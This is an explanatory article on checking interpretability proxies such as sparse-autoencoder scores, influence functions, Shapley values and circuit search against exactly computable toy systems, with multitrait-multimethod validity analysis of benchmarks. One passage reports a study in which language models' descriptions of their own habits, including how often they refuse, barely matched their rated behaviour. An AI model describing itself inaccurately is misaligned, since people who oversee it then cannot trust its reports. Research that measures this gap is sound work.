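# Validating interpretability proxies in large models against exactly computable toy systems

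## What is an interpretability proxy, and why does exact computation stop at small systems?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations. A large language model, which writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, has billions of weights, set by a training procedure rather than by hand. Researchers can read every weight and activation, but these numbers do not show what they usually want to know, such as which concepts the model represents or which documents it learned a fact from. They therefore use proxies, which are quantities that are easier to compute and are used in place of the ones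 they want.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a typical case. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to break a language model's activations into simpler parts, which they hope are the model's own features. They can't check this directly because no list of the true features exists. Instead, they use scores such as how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations and how few parts it uses to do so. To find out whether a good score means the SAE has found the true features, they test the scoring method on synthetic data generated from features they chose. If the method works there, they keep using it on the language model, where nobody can repeat the check.

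### Construct, definition, exact value, proxy

A single reported number usually involves four things: a construct, a defined quantity, an exact value and a proxy. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model learned from one training document. The construct is the document's contribution to the model's behaviour, which nobody observes directly. The researcher therefore has to define a quantity to measure, such as the change in the probability of a certain answer after deleting the document and retraining the model from scratch, averaged over the random choices made in training. The exact value is the result of computing that quantity in full. The proxy is what researchers report because the full computation takes too much compute. Here it is usually an influence function, a formula that estimates the change from the trained model alone.

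A proxy can go wrong at two steps. It may estimate the exact value poorly, for example by predicting a large change when retraining produces a small one. Or the exact value may be a poor guide to the construct. Suppose the training data contain two copies of a document, and the model learned a fact from them. Deleting one copy and retraining changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the fact from the other copy, so the exact value for each copy is close to zero. An influence function that matched retraining perfectly would also give each copy a misleading value near zero.

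The estimate and the definition need different evidence. Comparing a proxy with exact values can expose a bad estimate, but it can't show whether the definition was good. Not every estimation error matters, either. If a proxy is half the exact value for every document, it still ranks the documents correctly, and users often need only the ranking.

### The quantities in question

A feature is a direction in a network's activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as being written in French. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. An SAE rewrites each activation list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent and ideally corresponds to one feature.

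A network's computational graph shows which components feed into which. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers think produces a given behaviour. They commonly search for circuits by activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Attribution patching approximates this measurement for all components at once using gradients, the rates at which the output responds to very small changes in the activations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) points out that most current search methods are heuristics or approximations.

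Influence is the effect of a training example on the finished model. Retraining without the example gives the exact value, and influence functions estimate it.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures a solution's complexity. Training looks for weights with a low loss, meaning a low error on the training data. Around a good solution, the region of weights whose loss is at most ε higher has a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε is small, and the exponent λ is the LLC. A plain bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss lower λ.

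### Three ways to know the answer

In an exactly computable system, we can obtain the exact value of the defined quantity, sometimes from a theorem. For example, the learning coefficient has known theoretical values in deep linear networks, which are multi-layer networks with no nonlinearity. Because a formula gives these values, the networks can be large, with up to 100 million parameters in published tests. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an estimator that performs well under its assumptions will also perform well in a network that breaks them, or that the quantity tracks anything of interest there.

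Other small systems can be solved by brute force. A computer can test every possible circuit in a network of a dozen neurons, or retrain a small model on a small data set, leaving out each example in turn. These methods give exact values for a trained system without idealised assumptions. Retraining is less clean than enumeration because each run depends on a random seed, so the "exact" value is an average over many runs. Both methods still require a choice of what to compute. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four definitions of a minimal circuit. In their Boolean example with six nodes, a circuit of five nodes satisfies the weakest definition, while only a single node satisfies the strongest. Enumeration can also find several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well.

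The remaining way is to build a system whose correct answer is known in advance. A researcher can generate artificial activations as sums of chosen directions, as in synthetic tests of SAEs, or set a small network's weights by hand so that it carries out a known program. Scoring a method against the planted answer then takes only simple arithmetic. This is also the only one of these arrangements that helps check whether an exactly computed value measures the intended construct, because the planted answer stands in for the construct itself. However, a network trained on planted data may have solved the task in a way the experimenter did not plan, in which case the planted answer is wrong. The planted structure may also look nothing like what a language model contains. For example, data built from sparse, independent directions already satisfies the assumption on which an SAE relies.

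### Why large models are out of reach

Exactness fails in large models for three reasons: the number of combinations, the cost of retraining, and the lack of any known truth.

Shapley values show how combinations grow. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players according to what each adds. In interpretability the players are the inputs to a model, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. With n inputs, the credit for input i is

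φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, one adds the input to every possible combination of the others, notes how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a sentence contains both "not" and "good", and 0 otherwise. Adding "not" to an empty sentence changes nothing, and adding it to "good" raises the output by 1. Each case has weight one half, so "not" gets a credit of 0.5, and so does "good".

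Two words have four subsets. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576, which a machine that runs the model a thousand times a second can get through in about 17 minutes. Forty inputs would take it about 35 years. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2 to the power 1,000 subsets, a number with 302 digits, and no conceivable hardware could run the model on all of them. In practice, researchers sample by adding the inputs in random orders and averaging the resulting changes. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the step from estimate to exact value is fairly reliable here. The other step is less reliable, because researchers have to decide what it means for a token to be absent. They can delete it, mask it or replace it with an average, and each choice defines a different v and so a different exact value.

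The compute needed for retraining grows more slowly, but each run takes much more of it. Measuring the effect of each of 1,000 examples separately takes 1,001 training runs, or about 17 hours if a run lasts a minute. For a language model, a single run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the training data may hold billions of documents. Averaging over random seeds multiplies the number of runs. Measuring the effects of groups of documents adds even more, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of documents.

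The lack of a known truth is a different kind of problem from these two. With unlimited computing power, we could calculate every Shapley value and retrain the model without each document in turn. We still could not list the features a language model uses, because nobody has defined "the true features" in a way that a computer could calculate.

### How hard are circuit queries?

Many problems with an enormous number of candidate answers can still be solved efficiently, because a clever method avoids checking most of them. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether such a method can exist for finding circuits, which it defines as subsets of a network's neurons. It studies multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks and also form part of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language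 models. The basic query is to find a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the full network on one given input.

The query is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for everything in NP. The proof turns a known hard problem, Clique, into a circuit query. Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to each other. The network built from the graph has one input neuron, one neuron for each point, one for each line and one output neuron. A line's neuron fires only if the neurons for both its end points are in the circuit, and the output neuron fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 line neurons do. For k = 3, the circuit is limited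 to eight neurons (the input, the output, three points and three lines), and one that keeps the output on exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. A polynomial-time method for finding small circuits would therefore also solve Clique in polynomial time.

Adolfi and colleagues analyzed many variants in this way. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input rather than just one, the query is complete for Σ₂ᵖ (roughly, problems that would be in NP if answers to other NP problems were available instantly). Counting the circuits is complete for #P, the counting counterpart of NP. Keeping the network shallow does not help either, because the query is W[1]-hard relative to depth and several other properties. This means that, under a further conjecture, no algorithm can confine the faster-than-polynomial growth in running time to those properties. Under standard assumptions,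 finding the smallest circuit is also intractable under five kinds of approximation.

| Query about a multilayer perceptron | Result | What "no fast method" rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Small circuit that matches the network on one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Small circuit that matches it on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P ≠ NP; harder than the one-input query only if NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ |
| Number of circuits that match on one input | #P-complete | P ≠ NP is enough |
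| Small set of neurons to patch, given inputs | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Small circuit, with depth, largest weight and circuit size all kept small | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Polynomial time | Nothing; a fast method exists |

The quasi-minimal circuit in the last row is a practical alternative. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, though its other neurons may be superfluous. Suppose the neurons are deleted one after another, in any order. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some point deleting a single neuron must break a working circuit. Binary search finds such a point in about twenty tests for a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular methods which delete one component at a time are suited to this easier problem, which would explain why these methods often return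 interesting circuits that are not minimal.

The hardness results rule out fast algorithms only if certain conjectures are true. The one-input query has been proven NP-hard, but it follows that no fast algorithm solves it only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. This question was still open in November 2026, as Fortnow (2026) notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland*.

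The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture, has been refuted. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2 to the power cn for n variables, with some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) lists results that had assumed ETH, including that Clique takes time exponential in the square root of the number of lines in the graph. Together with the construction above, that result would have given a bound for circuits exponential in the square root of the number of neurons. The circuit bound now has no support, although nobody has shown it to be false.

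The W[1] results depend on the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], which implies that no algorithm can find a clique of k points in a running time where k affects only a multiplying factor, not the exponent on the graph's size. The conjecture remains open, but ETH, a stronger assumption, implied it, so ETH's failure removes one reason to believe it.

None of this makes circuits easier to find today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

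Another limitation is that these are all worst-case results. They show that, given the conjectures, every fast method fails on some networks, but trained networks may have helpful structure that the constructed ones lack. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

### Structure as well as size

Whether an exact answer is available depends on a system's structure as well as its size. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If a baseline value bᵢ replaces each absent input, then adding input i changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) regardless of which other inputs are present, so that is its Shapley value. Computing the Shapley values of a thousand inputs therefore takes a thousand multiplications, without evaluating the model on a 302-digit number of subsets.

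*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares multilayer perceptrons, single perceptrons (one weighted sum with a threshold) and free binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that never repeat a question along a path. Finding the smallest change to the input that flips the output takes polynomial time for single perceptrons and decision diagrams, but is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. The two simpler models differ on other queries. Counting how many ways of filling in a partly fixed input produce a "yes" takes polynomial time for a decision diagram but is #P-complete for a single perceptron, while finding the smallest set of inputs that settles the output is NP-complete for the diagram and takes polynomial time for the perceptron. Calling a model exactly computable therefore makes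 little sense without naming the quantity to be computed.

Nonlinear networks can also have usable structure. Networks built from the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are piecewise linear. Hadad and colleagues use verification software that can in principle determine whether a claim about such a network holds throughout a continuous region of inputs. In practice, verifiers often return bounds instead of exact answers because bounds are faster to compute.

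*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) audits a digit classifier that reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. It computes the smallest number of blocks one can keep without changing any prediction. That number is eleven on 510 held-out images and fifteen over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and both values are exact. Simas got the second number without running through the inputs, because the classifier is a decision tree and each leaf covers a box of input combinations that share one prediction. If two leaves with different predictions overlap on all the kept blocks, the other blocks can't be dropped, so it is enough to compare the leaves. For an arbitrary compact circuit, checking whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete, about as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

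## What does a multitrait-multimethod matrix test?

Nobody can compute most of the exact values for a large model, so the usual evidence for a proxy is that it agrees with another proxy. But two proxies may agree either because they measure the same property or because they work in similar ways and make the same mistakes.

Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't observe a person's honesty or intelligence directly. They judge a test by how its scores relate to other scores. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits (the constructs of interest) by several methods (the measuring procedures) and putting all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix. Comparing parts of the table shows how much the scores depend on the trait and how much on the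 method. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the matrix as a practical counterpart to the "nomological network", Cronbach and Meehl's idea of validating a construct by its place in a web of theoretical predictions.

### The matrix and its four criteria

Campbell and Fiske call every test a trait-method unit, because its scores reflect both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. When a teacher rates a pupil's honesty, the rating depends partly on how honest the pupil is and partly on the teacher's general impression of the pupil, which would also affect a rating of politeness. Variation in scores that comes from the procedure is called method variance. A single test can't separate it from variation in the trait, so the smallest useful design has two traits and two methods.

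Campbell and Fiske explain the matrix with invented data on three traits (A, B and C) and three methods. This is the part for methods 1 and 2, where A1 means trait A measured by method 1:

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | |
| C1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | |
| A2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | |
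| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how well repeated measurements of one trait by one method agree. The numbers below them in the top left and bottom right blocks are correlations between different traits measured by the same method. In the bottom left block, the bold numbers form the validity diagonal, which shows the correlations between the two methods' measurements of the same trait. The other six numbers in that block are correlations between different traits measured by different methods.

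Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Two methods that target the same trait should give clearly correlated scores, as A1 and A2 do at 0.57. This is evidence of convergent validity.
2. That correlation should be higher than those between variables with neither trait nor method in common. For A1 and A2 the rivals are 0.22, 0.09, 0.22 and 0.11, so the criterion holds.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits under the same method. A1 passes, since 0.57 exceeds 0.51 and 0.38. A2 fails, since it correlates at 0.68 with B2 and 0.59 with C2.
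4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern throughout. Here A and B are the most closely related pair under method 1, under method 2 and across the two.

The last three criteria concern discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits shouldn't agree too closely. Real tests often fail the second criterion, though it may look too easy to be worth stating. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data from a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. The test's three subtests correlated at 0.28 on average with each other, and at 0.33 with subtests of another type in a test of general mental alertness. The data provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

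Method variance appears when we compare the same two traits with and without a shared method. A1 and B1 correlate at 0.51, but A1 and B2 correlate at only 0.22. If the tests are about equally reliable, the extra 0.29 comes from the shared method. This effect is often large in real data, and it doesn't depend on human raters. Campbell and Fiske cite a study of rats in which hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48.

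Reliability and validity are both forms of agreement between measurements. Campbell and Fiske place them at opposite ends of a scale, with reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Running an influence function twice with different random seeds therefore tests reliability, while comparing its results with those of retraining comes much closer to testing validity.

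A measure can be highly reliable and still agree poorly with a different measure of the same trait. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 language models to describe their own habits, such as how often they refuse requests, in 300 questionnaire items repeated 30 times. The five resulting scales had reliabilities of at least 0.93. But when 151 people rated what the models wrote, their ratings correlated with the self-descriptions at only 0.09 on average. The human ratings were noisy, but not enough to explain the low correlation, because they correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models.

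### The algebra of traits and methods

A simple formula shows what the criteria can and can't detect. Suppose that each score, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1, is the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error:

x = aT + bM + e

T and M are the case's standing on the trait and on the method factor (for example, how favourably a rater sees a pupil in general). The loadings a and b say how strongly each affects the score. If the three parts are uncorrelated with one another and the loadings are the same for every test, the correlations depend only on a, b, the correlation between traits (ρT) and the correlation between methods (ρM). Take a = 0.6, b = 0.7 and ρT = 0.2:

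| Pair of scores | Correlation | Independent methods (ρM = 0) | Similar methods (ρM = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | a² + b² | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Same trait, different methods | a² + b²ρM | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Different traits, same method | a²ρT + b² | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Different traits, different methods | a²ρT + b²ρM | 0.07 | 0.46 |

When the methods are independent, the same-trait correlation is 0.36, lower than the 0.56 between different traits measured by one method, so the measure fails the third criterion. This is the right verdict, because the method accounts for 49% of the variance in each score and the trait for only 36%. If the methods correlate at 0.8, the same-trait correlation rises to 0.75 and the measure meets the criterion. A researcher who saw only the 0.75 would trust the measure more, even though the trait still accounts for only 36% of the variance.

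The last row of the table is worrying because the correlation between scores with nothing obvious in common rises from 0.07 to 0.46. The same-trait correlation is 0.29 higher in both columns, since the gap equals a²(1 − ρT) and doesn't depend on the methods. For this reason Campbell and Fiske think that researchers can often hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning shared variance specific to the trait, beyond what the methods share. In their invented data, methods 2 and 3 seem to share variance of their own. Same-trait correlations between these two methods run from 0.58 to 0.67, but correlations between different traits are also high, at 0.32 to 0.43.

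Contreras may have found a real case of overlapping methods. On one scale, for how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. Both the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings come from language models. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered only 25 models and did not correct for multiple tests.

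Even a complete matrix can fail to distinguish a poor measure with overlapping methods from a good measure of overlapping traits. The same four correlations in the right-hand column also follow from quite different values, with a trait loading of 0.87, a method loading of 0.31, fully independent methods and traits that correlate at 0.62. With these values, the trait accounts for 75% of the variance in each score.

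Campbell and Fiske encountered this ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor common to all the scores accounted for about 61% of the systematic variance. This factor could have reflected practical competence or the multiple-choice format that all the questions shared. Campbell and Fiske concluded that it couldn't be interpreted without adding more varied methods and less closely related traits.

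### Traits, methods and cases in neural networks

In psychology the correlations usually run over people. In interpretability, researchers have to choose other cases, such as SAEs, training examples, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) or attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between tokens). The traits are properties on which these cases differ, and in a full design each method has to measure each trait. Some possible designs are:

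| Cases | Two traits | Two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in one model | Effect on recalling facts; effect on matching verbs to subjects | Activation patching; attribution patching |
| Training examples | Influence on the answer to one question; influence on the answer to another | Retraining; influence function |
| SAEs | Whether each latent stands for one concept; whether the latents cover all the concepts | Human labels; a language model's labels |
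| Checkpoints | LLC for the loss on code; LLC for the loss on prose | Two ways of estimating the LLC |

Attribution patching is meant as a substitute for activation patching that needs less compute, so the two methods should largely agree on which attention heads matter for recalling facts. But attribution patching might give high scores to any head with large activations, whatever the task. Its scores for recalling facts would then correlate strongly with its scores for matching verbs. Comparing the two methods on only one task would not reveal this.

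Many common comparisons in interpretability can't separate trait from method. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed even if the model never uses the property, or by picking up something correlated, such as word frequency. "Decodable" and "used" are therefore different traits, but researchers usually measure the first with probes and the second with interventions such as patching. If the results disagree, the traits may really differ, or one of the methods may be poor.

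Claims about individual features have the same problem. *Case Study*, a web page that applies a validity checklist to SAE features, calls the evidence for convergent validity weak and notes that researchers seldom run discriminant tests. To show that a latent represents deception, for example, they would have to check that it stays inactive on sarcasm and fiction.

The choice of cases also affects the correlations. If the cases differ mainly in one respect, everything related to it will correlate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the "capabilities" that standard factor models extract from language models' test scores are often stand-ins for model size. Comparing heads within one model removes the influence of model size, but heads have their own common factors, such as the size of their outputs. If the cases hardly differ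 on a trait, even good measures of it will correlate weakly.

### Toy and large systems are not two methods

Toy and large systems can't serve as the two methods in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because a correlation needs pairs of scores for the same cases. If a researcher computes a proxy for 50 toy networks and then for 50 heads of a language model, no toy network is paired with any particular head, so there is no correlation to compute. Moving from toy to large systems changes the cases, as when a psychologist validates a test on students and then gives it to hospital patients. The proxy might correlate with the construct at 0.9 in the toy systems and at 0.2 in the large ones.

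Researchers can sometimes match the cases. They could choose 40 recipes for training an SAE, each with its own architecture and dictionary size, and apply every recipe to both synthetic data and a language model's activations, so that each recipe has two scores. They could also add the same documents to the training data of a small and a large model and estimate each document's influence in both. Matching allows three comparisons, each of which tests something different.

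Inside a toy system, researchers can compare a proxy with the exact value. If the exact value captures the trait, this resolves the ambiguity in the worked example. The poor measure correlates with the exact value at 0.6 and the good measure at 0.87, although their MTMM matrices are identical. Researchers can also use exact values to check whether two proxies share a method effect. Among cases with the same exact value, the two poor measures still correlate at 0.61, while the two good ones don't correlate. These figures hold only for the toy cases. The same two proxies may share a larger method effect in a large model, for example because both depend on an approximation that gets worse with depth.

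In a large model, researchers can study the cases they care about, but they lack exact values to check a proxy against. They have to compare proxies with one another, using a matrix like the one above, where a correlation of 0.75 may provide little evidence about the construct.

Comparing matched cases across the two systems tests whether a ranking carries over. If the best SAE recipes on synthetic data are also the best on a language model, that is some evidence for using synthetic tests to choose recipes. But the score on the language model is usually a proxy, so a low correlation may mean either that the toy ranking doesn't carry over or that the score is a poor proxy. A high correlation may come from a flaw that affects the score in both systems.

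### Criticism and repair

Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe several early objections to the four criteria. Critics objected that Campbell and Fiske gave no way to quantify how well a matrix meets the criteria, and that random error distorts the comparisons because an unreliable test correlates weakly with everything. Critics also pointed out that the criteria tacitly assume the methods are uncorrelated, which is false in the right-hand column of the worked example.

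Psychometricians responded with factor models, which estimate all the loadings and correlations in the formula from the whole matrix at once. With three traits and three methods, the full model has 42 unknowns, and the matrix has only 45 distinct entries, counting the diagonal. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the fitting procedure often fails to converge on an answer or produces impossible results, such as negative variances. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model. The worked example suggests one reason. If different loadings produce the same matrix, we can't tell from the data which loadings are right. Simpler models have these problems less often, but they restrict the method effects, for example by assuming that the methods are uncorrelated, and experts don't agree on which model to use.

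Researchers also disagree about what counts as trait and what counts as method. Campbell and Fiske already acknowledged that this depends on the tester's purpose, since one psychologist may study the tendency to agree with any statement while another treats it as a nuisance. The same question comes up in interpretability. If a head matters when researchers replace a name in the prompt but not when they scramble the whole prompt, the difference could be an artefact of the patching method or evidence of what the head does.

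Marsh and colleagues keep the criteria but apply them differently. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items where possible, estimate the correlations between the underlying factors to remove random error, and test each criterion statistically. They also treat the two sides of the design as equals, so the "methods" can be school subjects, occasions or raters. By that logic, the "methods" could also be toy and large systems, provided that the cases match.

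They tried this on 18,047 eighth-grade students, with five traits (such as interest and achievement) in each of five school subjects. The same trait in two subjects correlated at 0.43 on average, and different traits in different subjects at 0.15, so the data clearly met the second criterion. They met the third by only 0.04. If the school subjects are treated as the traits instead, the margin becomes −0.04 and the data fail the third criterion. Because the same data can meet or fail this criterion depending on that choice, the result means little unless researchers have decided in advance what counts as the trait.

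About a third of the variance came from particular combinations of trait and subject. The additive formula x = aT + bM + e can only include such effects in the error term, even though Marsh and colleagues had already corrected for measurement error. A similar effect in interpretability would be a patching method that works well for one task and badly for another.

Marsh and colleagues recommend more than 200 cases. With 25 independent cases, an observed correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.66. With 200, the interval is about 0.23 to 0.48. Language models have plenty of heads and training examples to use as cases, but training that many SAEs takes a lot of compute. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are too alike to count as independent.

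### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied this reasoning to benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. The models were the cases, and each correlation measured how similarly two benchmarks ranked them. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models scored too similarly and four because the scores depended heavily on answer formatting.

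A full MTMM design wasn't possible because nobody had built the benchmarks to measure every concept in every format. Desai and colleagues instead grouped benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and compared correlations within and between groups. Safety benchmarks often failed to converge, and those for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content sometimes had correlations near or below zero with others in their own group. Apart from summarization, benchmarks of different capabilities often correlated as strongly as benchmarks of the same one, so the results gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate traits.

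The format of a benchmark often mattered more than its concept. A benchmark's results for gender bias agreed more with its own results for racial bias than with another benchmark's results for gender bias, which fails the third criterion. Desai and colleagues also estimated how much a shared concept and a shared scoring format each add to a correlation between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The concept added 0.14 and the format 0.28. When they distinguished only between scoring by a language-model judge and all other scoring, the format added 0.53 and the concept no longer raised the correlation.

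The approach can also reveal that an individual benchmark may not measure what it is meant to. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, for instance, the model is told only that a man and a woman go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. It may guess the man because of a stereotype, or because it fails to detect that the text doesn't contain the answer.

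Some of these results have other explanations. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, so the high correlations between capabilities may partly reflect larger models doing better at everything. They also point out that safety concepts may have several independent parts, in which case two good benchmarks could disagree. They present refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) as a pair that the benchmarks do tell apart, but the two had a strong inverse correlation. A single trait, caution, could produce this if the two kinds of benchmark score it in opposite directions.

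### Is there a full matrix for interpretability?

Nobody appears to have published a full MTMM matrix for measures of a network's internals. The existing matrices for language models concern behaviour. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compares two questionnaires on the same five personality traits and counts correlations of at least 0.60 as convergence. Because both methods are questionnaires, the result lies nearer the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's scale. Contreras's comparison with rated behaviour is a harder test. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a grid of traits and ways of varying a prompt, also to test behaviour.

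The closest thing interpretability has to a multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which compares how different scores rank the same SAEs. Across SAEs with different architectures, 30 scores had an average correlation of 0.44. Among variants of a single design, 17 scores averaged only 0.08. Part of this drop is expected, because correlations are lower among cases that are more alike. But for one score, which tests how well a few latents identify a concept, the one-latent and ten-latent versions correlated at −0.4. Methods this similar should agree if both are reliable. The table also doesn't cross traits with methods, so it can't show whether two scores agree because they target the same property.

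Unreliable scores may be the first obstacle to a useful matrix. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines four automated scores for explanations of SAE latents. It measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated scores agree perfectly and counts as poor below 0.5. When only the text corpus changed, agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 across the four scores and two language models. Together, such choices caused more variation than the SAE's architecture did. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.15 and independent errors, their correlation can't exceed 0.15, even if both measure the same trait.

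A small matrix for circuits would be easier to make. Scoring every head in a model for two tasks, by both activation patching and attribution patching, gives four columns of numbers to correlate. Repeating the measurements on a second set of prompts would provide the reliabilities.

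## Do sparse-autoencoder scores track known features?

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more directly than most interpretability tools, because they can train SAEs on synthetic data with planted features and check whether the ones that recover the features best also get the best scores. Several 2026 papers did this, and their results cast doubt on some widely used scores.

### Why a low loss can reward the wrong features

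An SAE has an encoder, which turns a list of activations a into a longer list f of latent values, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation â of the original:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most latent values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to make this loss small:

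‖a − â‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets its weight. In the standard design, S(f) is the sum of the latent values. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps the k largest latent values for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some activations get more than k. JumpReLU learns a threshold that a latent must exceed to be active. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

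None of these losses refers to the true features, and a sparsity penalty can favour the wrong ones. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "golden retriever" as two perpendicular directions, both present at strength 1 whenever a text is about a golden retriever. The correct dictionary needs two active latents for such a text, with a total activity of 2. If the "golden retriever" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it reconstructs the activation perfectly by itself, with an activity of only 1.41. This lowers the penalty, but the "dog" latent no longer activates on texts about golden retrievers, which researchers call feature absorption.

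We have no list of a language model's true features that would reveal errors in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests whether SAEs help with practical classification tasks. Work on new SAE designs mostly relies on SAEBench, a suite of proxy scores from 2025.

### Planting 16,384 features

In 2024 Karvonen, Wright and colleagues evaluated SAEs on models trained on chess and Othello. Researchers know the state of the board at every move, so they can look for latents that track facts such as whether a knight is on F3. However, these facts describe the game, and the model may represent the same position with quite different features.

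Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, remove this uncertainty by planting the features themselves. Their standard data set has 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions. So many directions can't all be at right angles, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour (1 means the same direction or, ignoring the sign, the opposite one, and 0 means a right angle). Every activation is a weighted sum of the features that happen to fire, plus a constant:

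a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and cᵢ is its strength, which is zero unless the feature fires. Firing rates range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, with a long tail like that of word frequencies. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. For example, "dog" and "bird" could each fire only when "animal" does, and never at the same time. Weak random correlations also link the features. About 34 features fire at a time.

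The SAE receives only the finished sums. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

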